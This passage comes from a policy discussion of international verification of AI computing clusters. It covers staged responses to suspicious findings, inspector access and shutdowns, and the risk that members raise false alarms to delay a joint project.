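Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. The members would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. They could then check more samples from the suspicious area, and later let inspectors see material that is normally confidential. In an extreme case, they could switch off some or all of the cluster while they investigated.

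Distrust of the monitoring could lead to the same result. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states might then demand full access to one another's computing work or, as a last resort, disconnect their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. A member that wanted to delay the project could exploit this by raising repeated doubtful alarms. The members should therefore agree in advance what evidence justifies a pause, how long it can last and who pays for it.
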